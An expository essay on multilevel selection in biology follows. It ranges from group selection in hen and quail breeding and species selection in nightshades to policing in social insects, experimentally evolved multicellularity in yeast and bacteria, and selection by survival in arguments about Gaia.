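*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that older breeding theory assumed each animal's performance was independent of the others', so housing animals alone or together made no difference. Later theorists separated a gene's direct effect on its bearer from its effect on the bearer's neighbours, which many biologists now call an indirect genetic effect. Indirect effects are inherited like any other effect of a gene, but breeders can see them only in the bearer's neighbours.

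Let *D* be a hen's direct effect on her own egg count, *S* her effect on each cage-mate's count, and *n* the number of hens in a cage. Her total effect is *D* + (*n* − 1)*S*, which for the bully is 8 − 24 = −16. If cage-mates are unrelated, choosing the best single layers changes the flock's average in proportion to

Var(*D*) + (*n* − 1)Cov(*D*, *S*)

The second term is negative when hens that lay well tend to harm their neighbours, and it matters more in larger cages. If half the hens are bullies, the sum is 16 + 8 × (−6) = −32, so egg production falls even though the breeder always picks the best layers. If the breeder chooses whole cages instead, average egg production changes in proportion to the variance of the total effect, which is 64 here and can never be negative.

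Muir later tested this more directly by selecting two lines of Japanese quail for weight at six weeks. In one line he considered only direct effects, and in the other he also considered effects on neighbours. According to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, after 23 rounds of selection, weight had not increased in the first line and mortality had risen. The second line had gained about 0.5 grams per round, with a standard error of half that, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

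Effects on neighbours also vary between stocks. *Using pooled data to estimate variance components and breeding values* describes an earlier analysis of survival in three purebred lines of laying hens, which found large indirect genetic effects in two of them. Breeders therefore have to measure these effects in their own birds to know how much they would gain by selecting groups.

### How kin selection theorists can explain the hens

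In the bully example, a hen that refrains from bullying gives up 8 eggs and saves her cage-mates 24 in total. If the breeder chooses individual hens, then by Hamilton's rule restraint spreads only if *r* × 24 > 8, so relatedness (*r*) must be above 1/3. Restraint can therefore spread among full sisters (*r* = 1/2) but not among half-sisters (*r* = 1/4).

When the breeder selects whole cages, a hen breeds if her cage does well, however many eggs she lays herself. Sparing her cage-mates then improves her own chances too, so her restraint is no longer altruism in the biological sense. Kin selection theorists can therefore explain Muir's result by noting that the cages held relatives and that selecting whole cages made each hen's reproduction depend on her cage-mates.

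Relatedness matters even when breeders select whole groups. If relatives share a cage, gentle birds are mostly in some cages and aggressive birds in others, which gives the breeder more variation between cages to select from. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* compared birds in groups of relatives with birds in random groups, using a selection method that considered both the individual and the group. Body weight rose about ten times as fast in the groups of relatives.

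### From the laboratory to the wild

In the 1990s, Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded, according to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*, that group selection had been effective in every one. But the experimenters had created favourable conditions by keeping groups small, preventing migration and stopping whole groups from breeding. The quail paper notes that such conditions seem so rare in nature that most biologists think group selection is an unlikely cause of cooperation.

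Crespi notes in *Selection* that group selection needs large differences between groups and rapid turnover of groups. These conditions work against each other, because when groups often dissolve and form again, their members usually mix and the differences shrink. Both conditions can hold only if animals stay in their groups for most of their lives and mix briefly, as the mice do in Maynard Smith's haystack model. An experimenter can meet both conditions by founding each new population from a single old one.

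Wade's and Muir's experiments show that beetles and hens have the heritable variation that group selection needs. Fieldwork is needed to find out how often groups in the wild differ enough in their success for group selection to act. Darwin faced a similar difficulty when he used pigeon breeding as evidence. Breeders had shown that pigeons vary in ways that selection can build on, but he still had to argue that nature selects too.

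Field biologists have mostly used contextual analysis, which separates the effect of an individual's own trait from the effect of its group's average. Its first use in a natural population was a 1995 study of jewelweed, a woodland plant with two kinds of flower. Survival and the number of seeds from closed, self-pollinating flowers depended on both the plant and its neighbours, while the number of seeds from open flowers depended only on the plant itself. Donohue (2003) found that group selection in the Great Lakes sea rocket was more common in groups of siblings than in other groups. Kin selection theorists would expect groups of siblings to respond most strongly to group selection, because these groups differ most from one another genetically.

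Philson and colleagues (2025), in *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, applied contextual analysis to 19 years of records on wild marmots. They found selection on the social behaviour of both individuals and groups. They did not show that the marmots had evolved in response, which would also require the behaviour to be heritable. They also noted that only experiments could exclude causes they had not measured. For instance, a well-placed burrow might make its inhabitants both more sociable and more fertile.

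A well-known field experiment on spiders is not reliable evidence unless independent researchers can repeat it. In 2014 Pruitt and Goodnight reported that the ratio of aggressive to docile females in colonies of a social spider varied with colony size and the local food supply, and that altering the ratio changed how well colonies reproduced. Grinsted and two colleagues replied, in *Questioning evidence of group selection in spiders* (2015), that the data were unreliable and fitted selection between individuals equally well. *Group selection versus group adaptation* (2015) objected that the results did not show that the ratio was an adaptation of the group. More seriously, the editors of Popular Science's *Brilliant 10* (2015), a list that honoured Pruitt, later added a note about Pruitt's forgeries and a university investigation.

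Marín and colleagues argue that plenty of other evidence exists. They searched 2,950 articles and, with some additions from a second search, counted 280 studies that gave empirical support for multilevel selection. Of these, 180 were experiments and 100 were field studies or analyses of data from natural populations. To count as support, a study only had to measure selection at more than one level, even if selection between individuals was stronger. They left out 166 articles that called group selection merely possible or plausible.

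The count shows that selection above the individual occurs beyond flour beetles. But it is weak evidence of how common such selection is, because biologists tend to look for it where they expect to find it, and the experiments include 32 breeding studies and 19 psychology experiments. Some of the other evidence is indirect. In one study, ants of the same colony had surprisingly different venoms, and the researchers attributed this to selection for colonies that could exploit more kinds of food and repel more kinds of predator. They may be right, but this is weaker evidence than an experiment like Wade's.

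The review includes 21 contextual analyses of natural populations of plants and animals, including humans. In some, selection between groups was stronger than selection between individuals and opposed it. In others, the two were similar in strength and direction, or individual selection was clearly stronger. This variety makes it hard to claim that group selection is always negligible or that it usually prevails.

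### Plants that reject their own pollen

Species can also differ in how often they split into new species or go extinct. Biologists call selection due to these differences species selection. It is too slow for anyone to see the result in an experiment. The best-known evidence comes from plants.

Many flowering plants produce both pollen and seeds but reject their own pollen, a trait called self-incompatibility. Selection within a species can work against this trait. A plant that fertilises itself doesn't need a pollinator and passes on two sets of its genes in each seed instead of one, and its pollen can still fertilise other plants. Inbreeding may weaken its offspring, but flowering plants have lost self-incompatibility many times, so one might expect it to have become rare.

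Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues, in *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (2010), compared branches of the evolutionary tree of the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes, potatoes and tobacco. From the tree and records of which species could fertilise themselves, they estimated how quickly each kind of species multiplied or died out. Self-incompatible species, which cannot fertilise themselves, formed new species at a higher rate relative to extinctions.

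A simple model shows how this can preserve a trait that species keep losing. Suppose self-incompatible species lose the trait at a rate *q* per million years and never regain it, but their rate of diversification is higher than that of other species by *d*. Their share of all species eventually settles at 1 − *q*/*d*. If *q* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.25, that share is 60 per cent. With the same *q*, the trait disappears if *d* is 0.1 or less.

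Wynne-Edwards's critics argued that restraint would disappear within groups long before the groups died out. But a plant species may keep self-incompatibility for millions of years, which gives speciation and extinction time to act. Boris Igić, who led the study, described the result to UC San Diego (2010) as "an apparently unending competition between these two reproductive strategies".

The rival explanation here is ordinary selection between individuals, because a plant that rejects its own pollen benefits mainly by having healthier offspring. Kin selection adds little. Individual selection probably explains why self-incompatibility first evolved and why it can last a long time within a species, but it does not explain why species with the trait diversify faster. Nor is the success of these species simply a by-product of self-incompatible plants doing better than their neighbours, because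 self-fertilising plants often outcompete them within a species.

The comparison cannot prove that self-incompatibility caused the difference. Another trait that often occurs with it, such as a longer lifespan, might make species less likely to die out, and researchers cannot breed new plant families to test this. In 2015, Daniel Rabosky and Goldberg showed that the statistical method behind such studies often links diversification to traits that have no effect on it. A plausible mechanism supports the nightshade result, but comparisons across many plant families would be more convincing than a single family's evolutionary tree.

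Species selection may have preserved self-incompatibility, but it probably did not produce it. Crespi argues that species form and die out too slowly for selection among them to fit a trait closely to the environment, although it can make traits more common if they promote speciation or prevent extinction. The chemistry that lets a plant recognise its own pollen must therefore have evolved through selection within species. Biologists have tested species selection much less than selection between groups of organisms, and only two of the 280 studies reviewed by Marín and colleagues concerned it.

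## What stops selection among the parts from breaking up the whole?

A hen is also a group of cells. The distant ancestors of those cells lived and divided on their own, but her cells now maintain a shared body, and nearly all of them will die with it. By the argument that discredited Wynne-Edwards's theory of group selection, cells that multiplied at the body's expense should have taken over long ago.

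Biologists call the change from free-living cells to bodies a major evolutionary transition, a term John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made standard in a 1995 book. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes such transitions as events in which entities that once reproduced independently become parts of a new unit and share its reproductive fate. In other transitions, genes joined into chromosomes, ancient microbes merged into the complex cells of plants and animals, and some insects formed colonies in which most members don't breed. Kin selection explains much of the cooperation in bodies and colonies, whose members are relatives, but it can't explain why the merged microbes cooperated, because they were unrelated.

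The parts of an individual still vary and compete. A cell whose mutations make it divide faster leaves more descendants in the body than its neighbours, and the result can be cancer. In Tasmanian devils, the cells of a facial tumour spread from animal to animal and have become a lineage that outlives its hosts. Genes compete too. The *t* gene of house mice gets into more than its share of sperm. Transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere, make up about half of the human genome.

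In *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (2019), Ågren, Davies and Foster reviewed cases from genomes to societies and found that cooperation often depends on mechanisms that restrain selfish behaviour. These mechanisms can remove variation among the parts, remove the opportunity to gain by competing, or punish parts that compete.

### A fresh start from one cell

Most animals begin life as a single fertilised egg, so all their cells start with the same genes, whatever mutations the parent's cells had built up. If the egg carries a selfish mutation, every cell inherits it and has no unselfish neighbours to exploit. In the algebra that connects Hamilton's rule with Price's equation, the term for selection within groups is (1 − *r*)*c*, where *r* is relatedness and *c* is the fitness a cell gives up by cooperating. Relatedness is 1 in a group that descends from one cell,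 so the term is zero until new mutations arise.

*Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* tested this in *Neurospora*, a fungus whose individuals can fuse. When the fungus evolved under low relatedness, cheating types spread and cooperation broke down. In nature, *Neurospora* fuses only with close relatives.

A single-cell start prevents conflict but may not have evolved for that reason, just as the paws of Williams's fox pack down snow but didn't evolve to do so. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* offers a simpler explanation. In its model, a group that sheds one cell at a time often does best because the parent group stays as large as possible and keeps the advantages of size. The reduction in conflict could then have been a side effect.

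### Germ lines and fair meiosis

Mutations keep arising as a body grows. Many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in development, so mutations in other cells can't pass to offspring. A mutant liver cell may outgrow its neighbours, but its descendants die with the body unless they can spread to other animals, as the devils' tumour does. *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity* notes that theorists disagree about whether a body needs this early separation or whether the genetic similarity of its cells is enough.

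An early germ line doesn't protect an animal from its own tumours, so bodies rely on something closer to punishment. Cells with damaged DNA often kill themselves, and the immune system attacks tumour cells. Ågren and colleagues suggest that cell suicide may explain why elephants die of cancer less often than humans do, despite their size. Elephants have several copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, and their cells kill themselves far more readily after DNA damage.

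Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, also removes an opportunity for genes to compete within an animal. An animal carries two copies of most genes and passes one to each offspring, and meiosis normally gives both copies an even chance. Neither copy can then gain at the other's expense, so a gene spreads mostly by helping the animal have more young.

The *t* gene breaks this rule, but a gene that makes its carriers sterile also harms most of the other genes in their bodies. Selection therefore favours mutations elsewhere in the genome that suppress the harmful gene, and these can spread quickly. American fruit flies evolved a way to silence one transposable element, the P element, in less than 40 years. Biologists can overlook such conflicts because a harmful gene and its suppressor often occur together, and the harm may appear only when distant populations are crossed.

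### Policing in bees and wasps

Worker bees and wasps can lay eggs without mating, and these eggs develop into males. In honeybee colonies, other workers eat most of them. This punishes the layer only in a loose sense, since she goes unharmed. She has given up other work to lay an egg that produces no offspring. In some ants, nestmates punish the layer directly by attacking her until her ovaries shrink.

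Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculated how many workers should lay eggs if nobody interfered. In their calculation, a worker's own son counts as 1, and a sister or a sister's son counts as *r*, the relatedness between workers. If *e* workers lay and *w* work, one more layer replaces about 1/*e* of the colony's males with her own sons, a gain of (1 − *r*)/*e*. Without her labour, the colony loses about 1/*w* of its young of both sexes, a loss of 2*r*/*w*. The gain equals the loss when the share of workers that lay is (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

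| Males the queen mates with | Relatedness between workers | Predicted share that lay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 54% |

Full sisters in honeybees have a relatedness of 0.75, not the usual 0.5, because a male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. But a queen mates with about ten males, so many workers are only half-sisters, and more than half of the workers would be expected to lay eggs. Only 0.01 to 0.1 per cent do. If the colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40 per cent of the workers lay. But these workers also have less to lose by laying, because a queenless colony soon dies out.

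*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates killed workers' eggs more effectively. According to Softpedia's *Worker Females are forbidden to reproduce*, the share of workers laying eggs ranged from more than 30 per cent in an Asian paper wasp, where most of their eggs survive, to less than 0.1 per cent in the honeybee, where almost none survive.

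In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs in the species whose workers were more closely related, the opposite of what relatedness alone would predict. In queenless colonies, closer relatedness went with fewer laying workers, as Hamilton's rule predicts. So relatedness does seem to favour restraint, but policing can hide its effect. These results come from only ten species, nine of them from one family of wasps.

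Comparing honeybees with stingless bees provides separate evidence. Honeybee workers control how much each larva eats, so they can keep larvae from becoming queens, and only about one female in 10,000 becomes one. In the stingless bee genus *Melipona*, queens and workers grow in identical closed cells, so the workers can't ration the larvae's food. Up to 20 per cent of females become queens, the share that theory predicts if each larva controls her own development. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and the workers kill the rest.

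Workers may police because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. If a worker's own son counts as 1, her brother counts as 0.5 and her nephew as *r*, her relatedness to the other workers. When the queen has mated with more than two males, *r* falls below 0.5, so the worker should prefer brothers. An analysis of over 100 species found more policing where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons. But hornets also police, although their queens mate once. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* argues that biologists had neglected another explanation, that worker reproduction harms the colony.

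Policing also selects for ways to evade it. Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape destruction, possibly because the eggs chemically mimic a queen's, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill their queen.

### Snowflake yeast

To see how a new whole might begin, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, grew ten populations of initially single-celled brewer's yeast in shaken tubes. Every day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes, then moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to a fresh tube. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this favoured clumps. After the first week, they replaced the wait with a brief spin in a centrifuge.

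After 60 transfers, branching, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. They had a 34 per cent fitness advantage over single cells under this treatment, and apparently a 10 per cent disadvantage without it. The clusters formed because daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers, a change that *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces to the loss of a single gene's function. When a branch breaks off, all its cells descend from the one at its base. The clusters' shape therefore ensures that each new cluster starts with almost no genetic variation, without any adaptation against cheats.

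To test whether selection was acting on whole clusters, the researchers let nine further populations settle for 5, 15 or 25 minutes before each of 35 transfers. When given only five minutes to settle, clusters evolved to grow to more than twice their ancestors' size before reproducing, a trait that no single cell has.

In the original experiment, programmed cell death also became more common, apparently creating weak links where branches could separate. Of 17 detached branches with dead cells, 76 per cent had a dead cell at the point of separation, compared with 6 per cent expected by chance. In one population, offspring clusters fell from 40 per cent of their parent's size to less than 20 per cent, so a parent could produce more of them. Although a cell that dies this way leaves no descendants, its genetically identical neighbours do.

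*Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes ten populations after 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. In the five populations that could not use oxygen, clusters became about 20,000 times larger within 600 days. Clusters grew only about sixfold in the other five, which could use oxygen, because it could not penetrate far into a large cluster. Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) found that the largest clusters had evolved entangled branches, so breaking one bond between cells no longer split them.

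Yeast with doubled genomes dominated all ten populations within 50 days. Doubling makes the cells larger and longer, which makes the clusters larger, but yeast usually loses the extra DNA within a few hundred generations. When the researchers selected for small clusters instead for 70 days, 22 of 40 populations lost some or all of the extra DNA. Selection for large clusters had therefore helped to preserve the doubled genomes.

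In *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity*, a 2026 study of yeast with a mutation in a gene that helps control cell division, snowflake clusters also outcompeted single cells without any selection for sinking. Because the cells of a cluster are nearly identical, the yeast experiments provide little evidence about how a whole could survive serious competition among its parts.

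### Bacteria that need their cheats

Cells of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* compete in this way. In an unshaken vial of broth, they use up the oxygen below the surface. Mutants that overproduce a glue stay together after dividing and form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. But making glue slows a cell's growth, so new mutants that stop making it multiply in the mat until it collapses. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) asked in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* whether these faster-growing mutants could act as a germ line, carrying the mat's genes to a new vial.

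Each line started from a single type of glue-maker. After six days, its mat had to be intact and contain cheats. The researchers moved only the cheats to a fresh vial, where they had three days to produce glue-makers again by mutation. One colony of the most common glue-making type then founded the next mat. A line that failed at any step died out. In a first trial, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth cycle, mostly because their mats had produced too few cheats.

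In the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. When a line died, they replaced it with a randomly chosen survivor from the same population. After ten cycles, the evolved lines left more new mats than their ancestors had, although each mat contained fewer cells. The lines had become better at switching between glue-makers and cheats, but their cells grew no faster.

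In a control treatment, the only difference was that the researchers moved glue-makers and discarded the cheats. Those lines also left more mats, but their mats contained more cells, and the whole improvement could be explained by individual cells becoming better competitors. Selection between lines had operated in both treatments, so the alternating life cycle must have caused the different results.

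In the most successful line, a mutation had damaged a DNA repair gene. As a result, cells often gained or lost one letter in a run of seven identical DNA letters in another gene, which switched glue production off or on. Restoring the repair gene made the line switch more slowly and less reliably. Descendants of the line in which the mutation arose took over all eight vials of its population.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the fitness of lines had become "decoupled" from the fitness of cells. Three of these researchers later co-wrote *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which describes limits to this metaphor. It can mislead because the two measures of fitness cover different periods. The experiment measured cell fitness by the number of cells after six days, but a cell, however fast it divides,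 leaves no descendants in the long run if its line dies out.

### Policing behaviour and sorting wholes

Policing acts on what individuals do, while selection between wholes determines which wholes remain. A bee that eats a worker's egg immediately changes the outcome in that colony, whatever happens to other colonies. When Hammerschmidt and colleagues replaced a dead line, they did not alter any cell in the surviving lines.

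Selection between wholes can nevertheless produce policing. If colonies that police lose less work to egg-laying and so found more new colonies, policing will spread. Once policing is common, selection also favours workers that don't try to lay. In the bacteria, selection between lines instead produced a genetic switch that made the appearance of cheats a regular part of the life cycle.

Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, tested how much the switch mattered. They continued the most successful line for ten more cycles, with the switch either working or disabled, in standard vials and in wider ones where mats collapsed more easily. Lines with a working switch died out less often. In the wide vials, nearly all the lines without one died out, and the survivors descended from a single vial. A new switch, based on a different repair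 gene, had evolved among them.

Lines that kept the original switch in standard vials became slightly worse at completing the cycle. Every surviving line had the same chance of filling an empty vial, so heritable differences in fitness between lines came only from their chances of survival. Few of these lines died, so selection between lines was probably too weak to remove the harmful mutations that the damaged repair gene kept producing.

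## Can something that lasts but does not reproduce be selected?

In the bacterial experiment, selection between lines came only from their unequal survival, but the researchers filled each empty vial with a copy of a surviving line. Some biologists and philosophers think unequal survival can produce adaptations even when the survivors leave no copies. They developed much of this argument to defend the Gaia hypothesis, which concerns the whole Earth.

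### One Earth and no offspring

In the 1970s, the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that living things, together with the air, water and rock around them, keep the Earth fit for life. They called this system Gaia. For example, the Sun has grown steadily brighter since life began, yet the planet has never become too hot for life. Lovelock thought gases such as methane and ammonia had functions in this system, including controlling acidity.

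Dawkins objected to this idea in 1982, in a passage quoted by Meynell and Lopez in *Gaia*. He argued that animals evolved this kind of regulation because those with better regulation passed on more of their genes. For the Earth to have evolved its controls in the same way, there would have to be many rival planets, most of them dead because their controls had failed. The successful planets would also have to spread copies of their life to new ones. Nobody has seen any sign of this. Dawkins also doubted that selection within one planet could produce such controls, because it would run into the same difficulties as group selection. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle had made a similar point in 1981, arguing that damage to the planet might take thousands or millions of years to harm the organisms causing it, and by then they would have replaced the others.

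But regulation doesn't always require sacrifice. In Daisyworld, a model that Andrew Watson and Lovelock published in 1983, black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, while white daisies reflect it and cool the planet. White daisies grow better when it is hot and black ones when it is cold, so the temperature stays close to what suits both. Lenton, Daines and colleagues point out in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* that this is a special case, in which traits that help the individual also stabilise the planet. The model does not explain why real organisms would have such traits.

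### Selection by survival

Doolittle later argued in *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* that he and Dawkins had both been wrong, partly because lasting can take the place of reproducing. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard had already argued that it can, using the example of Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah. Its trunks look like separate trees but grow from one root system, which has survived for tens of thousands of years. Pando as a whole has no offspring, but it changes as new trunks come up and old ones die.

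Doolittle's own model, from 2014, starts with a number of entities that don't reproduce and that die out at random times. If an entity can acquire a change that postpones its death, the last few survivors will probably have acquired it. Suppose there are 1,000 entities, and each dies with probability 0.1 per step. Each survivor has a 1 per cent chance per step of a change that cuts its later risk to 0.01. The expected numbers are:

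| Steps | Without the change | With the change | Share with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 315 | 54 | 15% |
| 20 | 99 | 65 | 40% |
| 50 | 3 | 55 | 95% |

After 50 steps about 58 entities remain, and about 55 of them have a feature that none had at the start. If the feature had no effect on survival, only about five entities would remain, and about two of them would have it. Unequal survival therefore raises the share of survivors with the feature from 39 to 95 per cent. In the earlier example, by contrast, the sturdy objects were sturdy from the start.

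The change also gives an entity more time to acquire other changes. An entity without it has about an 8 per cent chance of acquiring it before dying. If a second change is possible, also with a 1 per cent chance per step, an entity that already has the first has about a 50 per cent chance of acquiring the second. Doolittle compares this to ordinary selection, where a useful mutation spreads, so the next one can arise in more individuals.

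The example makes the case easier by assuming that every change helps. Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues allowed for harmful changes too in *Alternative Mechanisms for Gaia* (2018). They simulated 10,000 separate biospheres of microbes, whose waste could warm or cool their surroundings. The further the temperature was from an ideal value, the more likely the whole biosphere was to die out. They compared these biospheres with others whose risk of dying out stayed fixed at its starting value.

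Selection by survival helped only when the starting temperature was far from ideal. When the starting risk of extinction was about 1 in 1,000 per step, many biospheres with changing temperatures outlasted even the longest-lived of those with fixed temperatures. When the starting temperature was closer to ideal, with a risk of about 1 in 5,000, biospheres with changing temperatures did worse on average, because random changes were more likely to take them away from the ideal than towards it.

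When the researchers also let temperature affect how fast the microbes grew, some biospheres regulated their temperature, because microbes that overheated their surroundings grew more slowly and so produced less heat. But the same sensitivity could stop life from getting established in a harsh environment.

These results describe what survivors tend to be like, not why a particular planet survived. In the example with 1,000 entities, nearly all the late survivors have the change, but any given entity had only an 8 per cent chance of getting it. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, note that the simplest form of the argument is little more than the anthropic principle, under which the Earth must have whatever properties observers need because otherwise nobody would be here to observe it. They think survival explains more if the surviving things also change.

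### Many attempts on one planet

In 2007 Richard Betts and Timothy Lenton proposed a mechanism they called sequential selection, which needs only one Earth. Unstable states end sooner than stable ones, so a planet that passes through many states spends most of its time in stable ones. Suppose each upheaval leads to an unstable state nine times out of ten. If unstable states last 1 million years on average and stable ones 100 million, the planet will still spend about 92 per cent of its time in stable states.

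Lenton and colleagues compare this to the homeostat, a machine that the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby built out of four bomb-navigation devices from the Second World War. It had to keep four quantities within set limits. When they strayed outside, the machine rewired itself at random until the wiring kept them in range.

For the Earth, the trigger might be a near-total freeze that leaves life only in a few warm refuges. As life spreads out from them, new organisms may make the climate nearly uninhabitable again, and the process repeats. Or they may happen to stabilise the climate, and that state lasts until a new kind of organism or an outside shock disrupts it.

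William Hamilton suspected that repetition over time alone could achieve some of what natural selection does, though he was sure that natural selection was much more powerful. Lenton and colleagues agree that sequential selection finds states that are good enough but cannot refine them. They suggest that selection by survival could then improve those states.

Sequential selection also requires life to survive every failure. If one freeze had killed everything, there would have been no further attempts. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, object that this assumption raises the question the Gaia hypothesis was meant to answer, which is why life has never died out.

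### The song and the singers

In 2018 Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen suggested that what lasts is a pattern of interaction, regardless of which organisms take part in it. They summed this up as "it's the song, not the singer", since a song can outlive its singers if new people keep learning it. Their main examples were cycles such as the nitrogen cycle, in which microbes convert nitrogen from one chemical form to another. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026), the modern nitrogen cycle has lasted about 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry out its steps have changed a great deal. Each step produces something that microbes able to perform the next step can live on. Doolittle and Inkpen say the cycle "recruits" such species.

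Boyle and colleagues modelled how two patterns of this kind could compete. In their model, four species recycle a nutrient by two routes, a short one through species A and B and a long one through C, D and B. The by-products of A and B gradually use up a buffer in the environment. When the buffer runs out, the climate changes abruptly, much as if a frozen store of greenhouse gas had suddenly escaped, and species C suffers. The short route then displaces the long one, even though selection within the species never favoured either route. When the climate takes twice as many generations to respond, both routes survive.

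The amount of the nutrient fell under the winning route, so the planet did not become better for life. Boyle and colleagues see a similar pattern in the rise of oxygen more than two billion years ago, when microbes that released oxygen made most of the planet uninhabitable for many others. Using a second model, they estimate the probability of the whole chain of events at roughly 1 in 20. This is a best guess that depends on assumptions such as the number of possible environments. They think this probability fits rare upheavals better than gradual improvement.

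The simpler explanation, which Boyle and colleagues treat as the default, is that these cycles exist because some organisms use the waste that others release. Both explanations predict that microbes that use oxygen would spread once oxygen was plentiful, so the rise of oxygen does not help us choose between them.

### Clade selection

Doolittle also answers the objection that Gaia has no rivals. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, and mammals are one example. Everything alive today belongs to a single clade, whose ancestor lived at least 3.5 billion years ago. That ancestor presumably had neighbours, and some of them must have founded clades that later died out. Life today is therefore the survivor of a population of competing clades, so Gaia can have had rivals without there being life on other planets.

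A clade can't reproduce, because any descendants it has are by definition part of it. Clade selection therefore depends only on which clades last and which die out, whereas species selection, as in the apparent success of self-incompatible nightshades, also depends on species giving rise to new ones. A clade is more likely to last if it contains many species that live in different places and in different ways. No single species has these traits, so Doolittle argues that selection for them must act on clades. He adds cooperation between species, including nutrient recycling, to these traits and concludes that global regulation could be an adaptation of the clade.

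A varied clade is plausibly harder to wipe out, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Lineages also die out by chance, so on a planet with limited room, one would eventually become the ancestor of everything alive even if all of them had been equally good at persisting. The survival of a single clade is therefore poor evidence that it had an advantage. Nutrients recycled by one clade can also feed its rivals, and a benefit that all clades share does not help one outlast another.

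### The Price equation without births

Bourrat (2023) points out in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia* that the Price equation does not require reproduction. The equation compares a set of things at two times and requires only a way to match the later members to the earlier ones, so a survivor can count as its own successor. In the example with 1,000 entities, the share with the change rises by about 2 percentage points between steps 10 and 11. Unequal survival contributes about 1.2 points (the selection term), and new changes contribute about 0.8 (the transmission term).

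With a single Earth, there is no variation between Earths, so the selection term is always zero and all change falls under transmission. But Bourrat splits the transmission term by looking at the planet's parts, as Price did with groups. Suppose the planet has four ecosystems of equal size, one that reflects sunlight (scored 1) and three that absorb it (scored 0), so the average is 0.25. If the reflective ecosystem doubles in size and replaces one of the others, the average rises to 0.5. This increase counts as transmission at the level of the planet, but at the level of the ecosystems it is entirely due to selection among them.

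This shows that natural selection can alter a trait of a single planet, but not that the change will help the planet stay habitable, since ecosystems that spread could also ruin the climate. Bourrat accepts that the equation cannot explain why free riders don't destroy the system. He thinks they are unlikely to, because a free rider would have to invade every kind of habitat before the first ones it exploited collapsed. If the damage stays local, neighbouring areas can also recolonise the ruined ones. That defence works less well for harm that spreads through the whole atmosphere.

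### Minerals and stars

If lasting is enough for selection, selection need not involve life. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, proposed a law of nature that covers stars and minerals as well as organisms. In all these systems, many parts can combine in an enormous number of ways, some process keeps producing new combinations, and the ones that function better tend to last. "Function" here can simply mean stability. About 20 minerals formed around ageing stars before there were planets, and Earth now has more than 5,900.

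The group, which includes the mineralogist Robert Hazen, distinguishes static persistence, such as a crystal's, from dynamic persistence. A star or a hurricane persists dynamically because it lasts only as long as it has energy to release. The group also proposes that selection favors the ability to generate new functions.

To measure progress, they use a quantity called functional information:

functional information = −log₂(*F*)

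Here *F* is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a given function at least as well as the one being measured. If one in 1,024 does, the functional information is 10 bits. Under the proposed law, a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions.

The biologist Jack Szostak introduced functional information as a measure in 2003 and applied it to short RNA molecules that bind to a chosen target. It rose in his experiments as he repeatedly selected the best binders and mutated them. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) reports that Hazen accepts that nobody can calculate it for most objects, including a single cell. He compares this to the asteroid belt, whose exact motions can't be calculated either, although engineers can steer spacecraft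 through it. The astrobiologist Sara Walker told the magazine that she did not see how anyone could test the law objectively. The asteroid comparison doesn't answer her objection, because engineers can check an approximate orbit against the asteroid's observed position.

Biologists had other complaints. *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (Lynch, 2025) accused physicists, chemists and geologists of announcing new principles of evolution without seeming to know the existing theory. Root-Bernstein's letter *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity* (2024) rejected the idea that evolution has a built-in direction. Arthur notes that selection sometimes favours simplicity, as when organisms evolve shorter genomes.

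A more basic problem is that the law has little content until somebody specifies the function. If better-functioning configurations last longer, the survivors will function better on average, almost by definition. When granite weathers, for example, its feldspar and mica break down and its quartz ends up as beach sand. Geologists can explain this by the chemistry of the three minerals, without a new law.

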